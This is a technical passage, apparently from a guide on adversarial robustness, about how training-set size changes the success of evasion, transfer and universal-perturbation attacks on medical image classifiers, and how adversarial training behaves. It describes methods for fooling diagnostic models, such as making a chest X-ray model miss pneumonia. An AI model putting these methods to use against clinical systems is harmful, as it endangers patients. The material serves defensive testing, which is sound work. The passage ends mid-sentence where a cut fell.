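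The share of images that a model classifies with high confidence can change with training set size, and this can change the overall attack success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of images with confidence below 0.95 and on 30% of those above. If 40% of the small-set model's correct answers are above 0.95, compared with 70% of the full-set model's, overall attack success is 60% for the small-set model and 45% for the full-set model, even though the success rate within each confidence group is the same for both.

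Sun and colleagues measured confidence at different training set sizes, and the median rose towards 1 as the training data grew. Other teams may not see this rise. The usual training loss keeps falling as the network becomes more certain of labels it already gets right, so a model trained on 2,000 images for 990 epochs can also become very confident. A team that stores the predicted probabilities for each test image can check its models' confidence with no extra work, and should do so before it explains a change in attack success.

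### Resistance that falls and then rises

Sun and colleagues used three standard collections: MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (60,000 training images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained a small convolutional network on each of the first two and a larger one, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. None of the networks had any defence against attack.

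They varied the training set size by drawing nested subsets of the real images. To go beyond the full set, they trained a generative network to produce new labelled images and added these to the real ones. They attacked each model with FGSM, FGSM from a random starting point, PGD and CW, and measured resistance as one minus the attack success rate.

On all three datasets, resistance to evasion first fell and then rose to nearly 100% as the training set grew. It began to rise with the fewest training examples on MNIST, the easiest dataset, and with the most on CIFAR-10, the hardest. The rise took more examples to begin under the CW attack than under the other attacks.

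They explain this by the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the model's label changes. They conjecture that with few images, the model learns a simple boundary that lies well away from most examples. With more images, the boundary becomes more intricate, which improves clean accuracy but leaves more places where a small change to an image can cross it. With enough images, they expect the boundary to approach the one that perfect knowledge would give, closing the gaps that attackers exploit. They warn of a "robustness trap", in which a moderate amount of extra data makes a model more accurate but easier to attack.

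The part of the curve where resistance falls as the training set grows is more worrying for a team with 2,000 images. If the team's task is on that part, the small-set test will underestimate attack success against the final model. Medical images are more complicated than MNIST digits, and the order of the turning points suggests that a harder task needs more data before resistance recovers. But results from three datasets of tiny images don't show where 2,000 or 100,000 chest X-rays would fall on the curve. Lower resistance also means only that attacks succeed more often, and robust accuracy could still rise if clean accuracy improved enough.

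There are two reasons to doubt the rising part. The generated images came from a network that had learned from the same collection, so they added no new objects, much as augmented copies add no new patients. The gradients also shrank towards zero as the training set grew, because the predicted probabilities were approaching 1. An attack that follows the gradient of the loss can fail when that gradient is near zero, even if the decision boundary is still close to the image.

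Sun and colleagues consider this objection and reject it because their models contain no mechanism designed to hide gradients. But saturated probabilities can weaken an attack even if nobody intended them to. When they widened the networks in another experiment in the same paper, the gradients shrank and resistance to FGSM and PGD rose, but the networks became more vulnerable to CW. They concluded that the extra width gave no real robustness. By that standard, the CW curve is the one to trust in the size experiment, and it did eventually turn upwards. The improvement may therefore be partly real, but FGSM and PGD probably make it look larger and appear to start earlier than it does.

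### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work covers much larger training sets, but with different attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Attack success was about 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training data, but larger training sets usually went with larger networks. When the researchers fitted training set size and parameter count together, the effect of tenfold more data shrank to 0.46 points, while tenfold more parameters accounted for 12.5 points.

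For a 50-fold increase in data, the two fits give a drop of 5.4 points or 0.8 points. The X-ray team can't use either figure as a prediction, because its full training set is less than a tenth the size of the smallest one in the comparison. The models also differed in architecture, training method and data quality. The DINOv2 family had trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and its largest model had the lowest attack success rate of all, 10.3%, even though some other models had trained on far more data. Zimmerli and colleagues found better evidence for an effect of data when they compared models of the same architecture within another family, CLIP, where those with more training data were almost always harder to fool.

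None of these attacks used access to the model. Zimmerli and colleagues say future work should test gradient-based attacks. A model may learn to handle a half-covered fox because its training images included many half-covered animals, and still fail when an image is changed using the model's own weights.

*Shapes are not enough* (2026), a particle-physics study, pairs a classifier with a detector that learns to recognise attacked inputs, and corrects attack success for the inputs that the detector catches. The corrected success was substantially higher with small datasets, largely because the detector had too few examples to learn from. A hospital system with such a detector could therefore look more vulnerable when tested with a small dataset, even if its classifier were no weaker.

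### Why more data could help or hurt

A simple approximation brings the possible causes together. Let m be the margin, the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, taken before the scores become probabilities. Let S be the sum of the absolute slopes of m over all the pixels, which measures how steeply the margin changes with the image. An attack that may move each pixel by ε can lower the margin by about ε × S, so it succeeds when:

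ε > m / S

The ratio m / S therefore estimates the smallest bound at which the attack works. If m = 3 and S = 200, it is 0.015, or about four grey levels. Suppose more training data doubles the margin to 6. The image becomes harder to attack if S rises to 300, which gives a ratio of 0.020, but easier to attack if S rises to 500, which gives 0.012, even though the model classifies it by a wider margin than before. The approximation treats the network as linear near the image, so it works best for small ε.

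More data can help a model place the boundary better. A model trained on images from 5,000 patients with pneumonia can rely less on incidental features of its training images, such as one scanner's contrast, that a small change can imitate. Its margins on new patients will be wider if the slopes don't rise as fast. A model trained on a small set is also more likely to overfit, memorizing its training images and leaving narrow margins on new ones.

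Labelling errors tend to have the opposite effect. If software misreads 5% of the reports, 2,000 images contain 100 wrong labels and 100,000 contain 5,000. A network that fits every label has to bend its decision boundary around each mislabelled image, which can leave correctly labelled neighbours close to the boundary. The network avoids this if it learns the general pattern and ignores the errors, and more data makes the pattern easier to find. The outcome depends on how large the network is and how long the team trains it.

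Longer training alone can make a model steeper. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) tracked the steepest slope on the training examples of two simple networks. During training, it grew 63-fold in the network with 256-unit layers and 40-fold in the one with 65,536-unit layers before levelling off. They also derived an upper limit on the slope that grows in proportion to the number of weight updates. When both models train for the same number of epochs, the full-set model gets about 50 times as many updates as the subset model, so training length may explain part of any difference in steepness. The margins also grow during training, so a steeper model isn't necessarily easier to attack.

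Confidence can mislead here because it changes with the scale of the scores. If all of a network's scores double, m goes from 3 to 6 and S from 200 to 400, so the ratio stays at 0.015 and the boundary doesn't move. But with two classes, the confidence rises from 95.3% to 99.8%, and the steps of the unsigned attack become about nine times smaller. The model would look more robust under that attack, although its robustness hadn't changed.

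Small subsets may also have fewer classes. Sun and colleagues found that networks trained to distinguish more classes were less resistant to attack, which fits the view of Ghamizi and colleagues that models with many labels are easier to attack. A model trained on a subset without a rare disease may therefore appear more resistant than one trained to recognize that disease.

### The Lipschitz bound

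The best-known theorem on this subject concerns the steepest slope a model must have in order to fit its training data. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between them. A small L means that the output can't change much when the input changes a little. If the margin is m and its Lipschitz constant is L, no change shorter than m / L can alter the label.

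Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that, under certain conditions, L must be at least of the order of

√( nd / p )

Here n is the number of training images, d is the dimension of the data (at most the number of pixel values per image), and p is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in the network. The full bound also has a factor for how closely the model fits the labels and ignores logarithmic terms.

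The result depends on several conditions. The labels must contain some noise, so that even the best possible model can't predict them perfectly. The network must fit the training labels with error below the noise level, which means it has memorized some of the noise. Its weights must not be extremely large, and its output must vary smoothly with them. The images must come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means roughly that a function without steep slopes stays close to its average value on nearly all inputs.

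Suppose the labels are coin flips. A fixed function without steep slopes is nearly constant on most images, so it is very unlikely to match n random labels. Bubeck and Sellke show that the chance is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic terms, a network with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions. The chance that at least one of them matches the labels is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

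If the team goes from 2,000 images to 100,000 with the same network and image resolution, only n changes. It grows 50-fold, so the lower bound grows by a factor of √50, or about 7. If the team also switched to a network with 50 times as many parameters, the bound would stay at its original value.

The theorem sets a minimum for L, and the actual value may be far above it at both training set sizes. For X-rays of 256 × 256 pixels, d is at most 65,536. With 24 million parameters, about as many as InceptionV3 has, √(nd/p) is 2.3 for 2,000 images and 16.5 for 100,000. This sevenfold increase does not imply that the full-set model will be seven times easier to attack. A small-set model with L = 200 and a full-set model with L = 100 would both satisfy the bound, even though the full-set model would be half as steep.

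The minimum may be much lower, because real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke guess that the effective dimension of a large photograph collection is a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count. Dividing d by 100 in the X-ray example lowers the two figures to 0.23 and 1.65.

Label noise also limits the theorem, which applies only to a model that has fitted the training labels beyond the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early can prevent such fitting. A team that keeps the weights with the best validation accuracy may stop before the network memorizes many wrong labels. After 990 epochs on 2,000 images, the small-set model may have memorized all its training labels, while the full-set model, after 20 epochs on 100,000 images, may not have. The theorem would then apply only to the small-set model, which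 would make the factor of 7 meaningless.

Even an exact value of L wouldn't give the attack success rate. L is the steepest slope across all inputs, including ones that look nothing like an X-ray, while attack success depends on the slopes and margins around test images. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training fit, worst-case slope and robustness on new data an open problem. Their bound also uses straight-line distance, but most attacks limit the change to each pixel separately.

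The factor of 7 depends on the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry condition and obtains a bound of order √(n/p), which still grows about sevenfold. Under a condition weaker than isoperimetry, Bubeck and Sellke say they could prove a bound of order n√d/p. This is lower than the original bound whenever the network has more parameters than training images, but it would grow 50-fold. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), which studies classifiers, stresses that the original proof relies on isoperimetry and is for regression, where the model predicts a number, although Bubeck and Sellke do extend their result to other loss functions. The theorem gives a testing team a reason not to assume that more data makes a fixed network smoother, especially when the labels are noisy and training is long.

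The team can instead measure steepness around its own test images, and a sample of them is enough. These measurements are far more informative than theoretical upper limits on L, which Khromov and Singh found to be almost useless for large networks. For a ResNet50 trained on photographs, the upper limit exceeded the steepest slope they measured by about 40 orders of magnitude.

Computing m / S for 1,000 shared test images takes one gradient per image, compared with ten for a ten-step PGD attack. When attack success falls between the small-set and full-set models, a rise in the typical m / S means the boundary has probably moved further from the images. If m / S hardly changes, the team should suspect that the attack is too weak, and try signed steps, more steps, or CW before attributing the drop to the extra data.

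## Testing evasion through a substitute model

An outsider who wants to fool a hospital's X-ray classifier without access to its weights usually has to develop the attack on a substitute model, so the result depends on both the hospital's training set and the attacker's. The most direct medical evidence comes from *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2021), which tested attacks on models trained on a large dataset and models trained on a tenth of it. Some of the small-set models were barely affected by attacks that seriously damaged the large-set models' performance. A team that tested only models trained on a subset could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

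### From the substitute to the target

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains the substitute on images that resemble the target's, uses FGSM or PGD to alter images so that they fool the substitute, and submits the altered images to the target. The attacker doesn't adapt the images to the target, so the attack works only if the changes that fool the substitute also fool the target.

The white-box approximation ε > m / S, where m is the target's margin and S its total slope, can be extended to this case. An attacker who relies on a substitute moves some pixels the wrong way, because the two models' slopes have opposite signs there. Let a be the share of S that comes from pixels where the signs agree. A single-step attack then lowers the target's margin by about ε × S × (2a − 1), so it succeeds when:

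ε > m / ( S · (2a − 1) )

In the earlier example (m = 3 and S = 200), a white-box attack, for which a = 1, needed an ε of 0.015. A transfer attack needs 0.075, or about 19 grey levels, when a = 0.6, and does no better than random noise when a = 0.5.

The hospital's training set affects m, S and a, while the attacker's training set affects only a. Agreement between the models also appears to matter in experiments outside medicine. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that transfer success depended most closely on the substitute's smoothness and its similarity to the target.

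### Targets trained on a tenth of the data

Bortsova and colleagues studied three tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye, classifying diseases in ChestX-ray14, and finding breast cancer metastases in small patches of lymph node tissue. They split each development set in half by patient. They trained target models on one half, or a tenth of it, and substitutes on the other half. Some models started from random weights. Others were pre-trained, starting from weights already learned on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million everyday photographs.

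They attacked with FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.02, which is about 2.5 grey levels out of 256 because their pixel values ran from −1 to 1. This was the largest bound at which the changes still looked subtle to them in all three kinds of image. Shuffling the same changes among the pixels lowered the scores by at most 0.01, so the damage came from the direction of the changes and not from added noise.

They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the model always scores the healthy image higher. The table gives averages over the two attacks and two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. In each row, the target and substitute had the same architecture and the same kind of starting weights, but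 no patients in common.

| Task | Starting weights | Target's development images | AUC before attack | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | ImageNet | 3,906 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Eye photographs | Random | 3,906 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Eye photographs | Random | 39,030 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Chest X-rays | ImageNet | 3,989 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Chest X-rays | Random | 3,989 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Chest X-rays | Random | 43,657 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
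| Lymph node tissue | ImageNet | 14,892 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Lymph node tissue | Random | 14,892 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Lymph node tissue | Random | 147,456 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

With random starting weights, the attack reduced the AUC of the small-set targets by between 1% and 4%. It reduced the AUC of the large-set targets by 35% on eye photographs, 25% on X-rays and 23% on tissue. A developer who tested only the small-set models would have concluded that transfer attacks were almost harmless.

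A small training set doesn't guarantee this apparent safety. The pre-trained eye model had the same 3,906 development images as the model that barely changed, yet under attack it ranked the healthy eye above the diseased one in 87% of pairs. When the substitute had a different architecture, the attack still lowered the eye model's AUC to 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

### Why the weak models looked robust

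The small-set eye model's AUC of 0.61 is only 0.11 better than guessing, so an attack that reduced the model to guessing would lower its AUC by 18%. The same attack result would lower the large-set model's AUC of 0.86 by 42%. Percentage losses therefore make weak models look robust. Under attack, the two models had similar AUCs of 0.60 and 0.56 despite their very different percentage losses, and both AUCs are too low to be useful in an eye clinic.

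But the low starting point explains only part of the difference. An attack can push the AUC well below 0.5, as it did for the pre-trained eye model, so the weak model's AUC could have fallen by more than 0.11. The tissue result is also hard to explain by a low starting point. The small-set tissue model started at 0.81 and lost only 0.03 of its 0.31 advantage over guessing, while the large-set model lost 0.20 of 0.37.

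Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero also found that weak clean performance wasn't the whole explanation. Under FGSM, the ABMIL network retained the largest share of its clean score but had the lowest remaining score. Under PGD, it again retained the largest share, 30%, and also had the highest remaining score.

A likely explanation for the rest is that the small-set target and the substitute had learned different features. Suppose the substitute has learned to recognize tiny haemorrhages in the retina and the target hasn't. Changing the pixels that make up a haemorrhage then fools the substitute but hardly affects the target's score. In the formula, a is then close to 0.5. With m = 1, S = 200 and a = 0.52, the transfer attack would need an ε of 0.125, or about 32 grey levels, while a white-box attack would need only 0.005, or about one. This model would look robust in a transfer test even though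 it was fragile.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* describes a similar gap for malaria microscopy. The attacker had the clinical images but built the substitute with a different architecture. At ε = 0.03, the attack reduced the substitute's accuracy to zero. The target model was still 82% accurate on the transferred images at ε = 0.1, although it was highly vulnerable to white-box attacks. If a model trained on a small set resists transferred attacks, the team should therefore also test it with attacks that use the model's own gradients before calling it robust.

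### Which size made the difference?

For the randomly initialised models, Bortsova and colleagues used the same substitute data to attack the large-set and small-set targets, and none of it overlapped with the targets' data. Only the target's development set changed, but shrinking it meant that the substitute went from having about as much data as the target to having about ten times as much. The small-set target may have been harder to attack because it had learned little, or because it differed too much from a substitute with ten times its data. Testing it against an equally small substitute would help to separate these explanations.

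In practice, either the attacker or the target may have more training data. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on commercial vision services, notes that attackers usually have much less data than the services they target. In medicine, however, an attacker can download more than 100,000 chest X-rays from a public collection, while a hospital may have trained its model on a few thousand of its own.

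The X-ray team could train targets on 2,000 and 100,000 images, train substitutes on a small and a large set from other patients, and test all four combinations. It can submit the same altered images to both targets, so it needs to compute them only once for each substitute. Each extra combination then takes one pass through the test images. Comparing the targets under a fixed substitute shows the effect of the hospital's training set size, and comparing the substitutes against a fixed target shows the effect of the attacker's.

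### How much data the attacker needs

Bortsova and colleagues varied the attacker's data while keeping the target fixed. They halved the substitute's training set and again attacked the randomly initialised targets trained on the large set, using the same architecture. The target's AUC under attack rose from 0.56 to 0.75 on eye photographs and from 0.56 to 0.59 on X-rays, so the attack became weaker. On tissue, the AUC fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65. Halving the attacker's data can therefore weaken an attack a great deal, but here it did so only on eye photographs.

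Attacks were more effective in all three tasks when the substitute trained on the same images as the target instead of an equally large separate set. The AUC under attack fell from 0.56 to 0.44 on eye photographs, from 0.56 to 0.48 on X-rays and from 0.67 to 0.41 on tissue. A team that trains its substitute on its own development subset is therefore testing against an attacker who has obtained the hospital's data. This may be the right test for a model built on public images, but it is too pessimistic for a model built on private ones.

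A substitute's clean accuracy is a poor guide to how dangerous its attacks are. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found with everyday photographs that stopping a substitute's training early often made its attacks transfer better, although the benefit was weak for MobileNetV2. The choice of attack can also mislead. PGD is normally stronger than FGSM in white-box tests, but in one transfer test on eye photographs by Bortsova and colleagues, FGSM lowered the AUC to 0.44 and PGD only to 0.56. PGD's repeated steps may fit the changes too closely to the substitute. A team comparing training set sizes should try both attacks, and more than one stopping point for the substitute, before attributing a difference in robustness to the amount of data.

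Some attackers don't need a substitute model. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern of small changes that fools a model on many different images, so the attacker can compute it once and reuse it. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, built such patterns by querying the target directly. They tried small random changes to the pattern and kept those that lowered the target's total confidence in its original labels. This doesn't require the target's weights, but with 100 images and the 5,000 rounds they allowed, it could take up to a million predictions.

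On photographs of skin lesions, a pattern made from 100 images changed the predicted label of more than 50% of new images for Inception V3 and VGG16, and about 30% for ResNet50. With 500 images, the rate was above 60% for all three models. With 1,000, it was between 72% and 79%, compared with 5% to 14% for random patterns of the same size. The patterns changed a larger share of labels on the images used to make them than on new ones, but the gap narrowed as the number of images grew. This gap is a form of overfitting, so testers should measure success on images that were not used to make the pattern.

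The targets stayed the same throughout this experiment, so the rate for ResNet50 rose from about 30% to 72% only because the attacker had ten times as many images. A team that makes its patterns from a subset at first and from the full set later may wrongly conclude that its model has become weaker, when the attack has improved.

*Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) reports even higher rates for attackers with access to the weights. Using all 7,000 skin training images, they changed 88% to 92% of the labels for the same three architectures. These attackers had both more images and more access, so the increase isn't due to the number of images alone. Attackers with 100 images and no access to the weights still achieved more than half of that rate for two of the three models.

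An attacker who has the model's weights may not need any medical images. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, made universal patterns from 100,000 ordinary photographs. Against a pre-trained Inception V3, these patterns changed the label of about 80% of skin images and about 50% of chest X-rays. Half of the X-ray test set was normal and half showed pneumonia, and under attack the model called most images normal, so it missed most of the pneumonia cases.

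### What pre-training does to a small training set

Minagi and colleagues suspected that patterns made from photographs worked because the medical models had started from ImageNet weights and stayed close to them, so they trained Inception V3 again from random weights. On skin images, the pattern made from photographs now changed 50% of the labels, compared with 93% for a pattern made from the medical training images. On chest X-rays, the figures were 22% and 46%. On retinal scans, each pattern changed about 75% of the labels, so random weights did not always help. The size limit for attacks on these models was also twice the limit for the pre-trained ones, which makes the drop on skin images and X-rays more convincing.

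A network that starts from random weights and trains on 2,000 X-rays has learned only from those images, while a pre-trained network has also learned from more than a million photographs. When the subset and full-set models start from the same pre-trained weights, the subset determines only how its model adapts to X-rays. Much of what an attacker can exploit may already be in those starting weights, which don't depend on the size of the medical training set.

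If so, tests on small sets should predict full-scale vulnerability better for pre-trained models. The results from Bortsova and colleagues only partly support this. For pre-trained targets developed on the full half, the attack lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.00 on eye photographs, from 0.78 to 0.31 on X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.61 on tissue. The small-set test predicted the result for eye photographs, since that model's AUC also collapsed. But it understated the vulnerability on X-rays, where the small-set model kept 84% of its AUC and the large-set model kept only 40%.

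These large-set attacks had an extra advantage because the substitutes had trained on the same images as the targets. Among the randomly initialised models, sharing images reduced the retained share of AUC by 14 percentage points on eye photographs, 11 on X-rays and 30 on tissue. The small-set and large-set pre-trained models differed by 15, 44 and 23 points respectively. If sharing images matters about as much for pre-trained models, it could explain nearly all of the difference on eye photographs and all of it on tissue, but only about a quarter on X-rays.

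Even the direction of an effect may change with training set size. On the full half of the tissue data, pre-training made transfer attacks less effective, with an AUC under attack of 0.61 with pre-training and 0.41 without it. On a tenth of the data, pre-training made them more effective, and the AUC was 0.73 with pre-training and 0.78 without it. The shared images could have contributed to this reversal too, and the second gap is small enough that it might disappear over repeated training runs. The reversal is still a reason not to judge from a subset whether pre-training is safe.

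The substitute's starting weights also matter. The pre-trained eye model developed on the large set had an AUC of 0.00 under attacks from pre-trained substitutes and 0.80 under attacks from randomly initialised ones. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that models with the same starting point end up with similar decision boundaries, partly because they retain some of the same ImageNet features. A real attacker can download the same public weights, so a team testing a pre-trained model should start its substitute from those weights.

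They also advise developers to consider random weights as a partial defence, provided that performance doesn't suffer much. How much it suffers depends on the amount of data. Giving up pre-training lowered the eye model's clean AUC by 0.08 on the full half (0.94 to 0.86), but by 0.27 on a tenth of it (0.88 to 0.61). A team working on a subset would reject this option because of the large loss in performance, and might never try it on the full set, where the loss is much smaller.

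### Medical foundation models

A foundation model is a large network, trained on a very large general collection, that others adapt to particular tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, computed one universal pattern on a single pathology model, UNI2-h. The pattern lowered the accuracy of that model and of six others whose weights they had not used in the attack. On a tumour collection that they had not used to make the pattern, accuracy fell by 16.1 to 51.6 points, depending on the model.

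The foundation models stayed frozen, and only a linear classifier was trained on top of each, so a hospital's labelled images affect only the last layer. Going from 2,000 labelled images to 100,000 would change how the classifier uses the foundation model's features, but the attack would still disrupt the same features. A test on a small labelled set may therefore be more informative here than for a network trained from scratch, although a better-trained classifier might rely less on the most fragile features.

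Fine-tuning, which continues to train the foundation model's own weights, can change the features themselves. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes fine-tuning seven pathology models to reduce the influence of differences in staining and scanners. On 9 of 16 datasets, all seven lost less F1 under attack after fine-tuning. On the lymph node collection that Bortsova and colleagues had used, the loss shrank by an average of 18.4 points. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) used noise, blur and similar faults, rather than deliberate attacks, to test models that outline structures in medical images. Fine-tuning all the weights gave slightly more stable results than fine-tuning only one part of the network, with average losses in overlap with the correct outline of 0.025 and 0.029 respectively.

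These comparisons are between fine-tuning methods, so the X-ray team can't use them to predict the effect of more fine-tuning images. Measuring that effect would require fine-tuning the same foundation model on 2,000 and on 100,000 images, then attacking both versions with the same transferred images and with images made using each version's own gradients. Published tests like this appear to be rare.

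## Comparing defences on small and large training sets

A team whose X-ray classifier is easy to fool will probably compare defences on its development subset, and that comparison can favour the wrong one. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, trained classifiers on small and large parts of the same photograph collection. Adversarial training, the defence they tested, made the models less robust when trained on the small parts but more robust when trained on the large ones. The reversal occurred with attacks that hide or distort part of the object. It seems much less likely with PGD, although PGD tests on small sets have other problems.

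### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here n is the number of training images, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is its label, and δᵢ is a change that moves no pixel by more than ε. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted change to each image that raises the loss L the most. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses the weights that minimize the average of those worst losses. When ε = 0, no change is permitted, and the formula describes normal training.

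Nobody can solve the inner maximum or the outer minimum exactly for a realistic network, so training alternates between PGD steps and weight updates. The ε used in training can differ from the one used in testing. For other kinds of attack, the inner maximum is taken over a different set of changes, such as all the places where a sticker could go.

The formula covers only the training images, and a network can do well on those but badly on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a large network on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The network classified almost all of the attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of the attacked test images. A shortage of training images may therefore limit this defence even when training goes well.

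### A defence that hurts on small sets

Clarysse and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with a black square of 2 × 2 pixels, which covers 4 of the 1,024 pixels and leaves the object easy for a person to recognise. At test time they tried every position, about 900 per image, so a weak attack can't explain their results. Trying every position was too slow for training, so they used the gradient to pick four promising positions and trained on the worst of them.

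They compared normal and adversarial training on subsets of different sizes. Adversarial training gave lower robust accuracy than normal training with few images and higher robust accuracy with many. They also trained four other networks on 500 images, 50 from each class. The table gives their results, with error rates converted to accuracies. The last column is the share of all test images whose predicted label the attack could change.

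| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | Normal | 56% | 36% | 50% |
| ResNet34 | Adversarial | 48% | 34% | 40% |
| ResNet50 | Normal | 55% | 38% | 47% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial | 47% | 32% | 45% |
| VGG11 | Normal | 60% | 45% | 43% |
| VGG11 | Adversarial | 52% | 37% | 34% |
| VGG16 | Normal | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| VGG16 | Adversarial | 50% | 35% | 42% |

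Adversarial training lowered the robust accuracy of all four networks by 2 to 8 points. But the attack changed fewer of their predicted labels, so a team that measured only changed labels would have called the defence a success. The attack success rate, calculated from accuracy with and without the attack, fell for ResNet34 (36% to 29%) and VGG16 (32% to 30%) but rose for VGG11 (25% to 29%) and slightly for ResNet50 (31% to 32%).

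The networks became more consistent partly by giving stable wrong answers, which don't count towards robust accuracy, and clean accuracy fell by 8 or 9 points. But on larger subsets, the gain in consistency outweighed the loss of clean accuracy.

The 2-point loss for ResNet34 could be chance, but four losses out of four are harder to dismiss. Clarysse and colleagues used the same random subset for every run of a given size and varied only the seed, so their results don't show how much the outcome depends on which 500 images they drew.

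They tuned each training method separately, choosing the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) that gave the lowest robust error on held-out images. The best weight decay was 100 to 300 times larger for normal training than for adversarial training, so tuning one method and copying its settings to the other would have made the comparison unfair.

A more thorough inner search, which tries more mask positions during training, did not help either. On 500 images, it made the predictions more consistent but reduced clean accuracy even more, so robust accuracy fell further. This conflicts with developers' usual assumption that training against a stronger attack gives a stronger defence.

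The training set size at which adversarial training starts to help varies with the task and the attack. Clarysse and colleagues also trained a ResNet50, pre-trained on ImageNet, to tell water birds from land birds. When the attack brightened or darkened the bird, adversarial training hurt with fewer than 200 training images and helped with more. When the attack added motion blur to the bird, adversarial training hurt with 20 images but helped with 50. Stopping training early reduced the harm but did not remove it. With 20 images and the lighting attack, robust accuracy was 66.5% after adversarial training and 70.9% after normal training, both stopped early.

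The team's 2,000 X-rays are well above these two crossing points. That may be somewhat reassuring if the task has two common classes and the team starts from pre-trained weights, but less so for a condition that appears in only 20 of the images.

### Why weakening the signal hurts most when images are few

Clarysse and colleagues explain the harm with a linear classifier. Each example has d features. The first is the signal, which equals +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The remaining d − 1 features are noise with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to the class. The attacker can move the signal towards the other class by up to ε, which is less than r/2, so an ideal classifier that used only the signal would always be correct, even under attack.

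With fewer examples than noise features, a classifier can also separate the training examples by their noise alone, because any few examples differ by chance in so many ways. Let γ be the margin by which it can do this. It is roughly √((d − 1)/n), so it shrinks as the number of examples n grows. Training to convergence then produces a classifier that weights signal and noise in the ratio

(r − 2ε_train) : 2γ

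where ε_train is the perturbation bound used in training. Normal training has ε_train = 0. Adversarial training shrinks the signal in the training examples, which makes the noise look more useful by comparison. The share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong under an attack of size ε_test is

Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train) · (r/2 − ε_test) / γ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

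Take r = 12, d = 1,000 and an attack of size 4. With 50 examples, γ is about 4.5. Normal training weights signal and noise in the ratio 12 to 9, and its robust accuracy is about 99.6%. Adversarial training with ε_train = 4 makes the ratio 4 to 9, and robust accuracy falls to about 81%. With 500 examples, γ falls to about 1.4, and both classifiers are more than 99% accurate under attack. (These figures use the middle of the range that the theorem allows for γ, and with 50 examples the true value could differ noticeably.)

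The theorem shows that, in this setting, robust error rises with ε_train whenever n is below d − 1. It therefore explains why the harm fades as the training set grows, but not why adversarial training eventually becomes better than normal training, for which the evidence is experimental.

### How far the reversal depends on the attack

The argument depends on the attack removing information about the true class. Clarysse and colleagues call such attacks directed attacks, and their masks, blur and lighting changes are examples. They prove the same result for an attacker who can change the features by a limited total amount, since the most effective attack is then to change only the signal. They don't prove it for the usual attack on medical images, in which every pixel may change by up to ε.

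Schmidt and colleagues used that kind of attack, and their results show no sign of the same reversal. They adversarially trained networks on nested subsets of three datasets, with several values of ε_train, and tested them with 20 steps of PGD. For almost every test bound, the most robust network was one trained with the largest ε_train.

A small subset will therefore probably show correctly that adversarial training helps against PGD. If the X-ray team is worried about an object covering part of a lesion, or a dark or blurred region, it could wrongly reject a defence based on a small subset when that defence would work on the full set. No medical study appears to have tested for this reversal.

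### Why robust accuracy needs more images

Even if a small training set correctly shows that a defence helps, it may give a poor estimate of how much. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, learning to resist attacks takes far more examples than learning to classify unaltered inputs.

Their model has two classes with opposite averages, θ* and −θ*. Each example has d features and equals its class average plus random noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. The features of θ* are about 1 in size, while σ is on the order of d^(1/4). A 256 × 256 pixel image has d = 65,536 and d^(1/4) = 16, so the noise in any one feature can be much larger than the signal. The features together are still very informative because the noise largely cancels when a classifier adds them up.

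In this model, a single labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. If a linear classifier simply uses that example as its weights, its error on unaltered examples is at most 1% with high probability. The number needed for robust accuracy, n_robust, lies between two limits:

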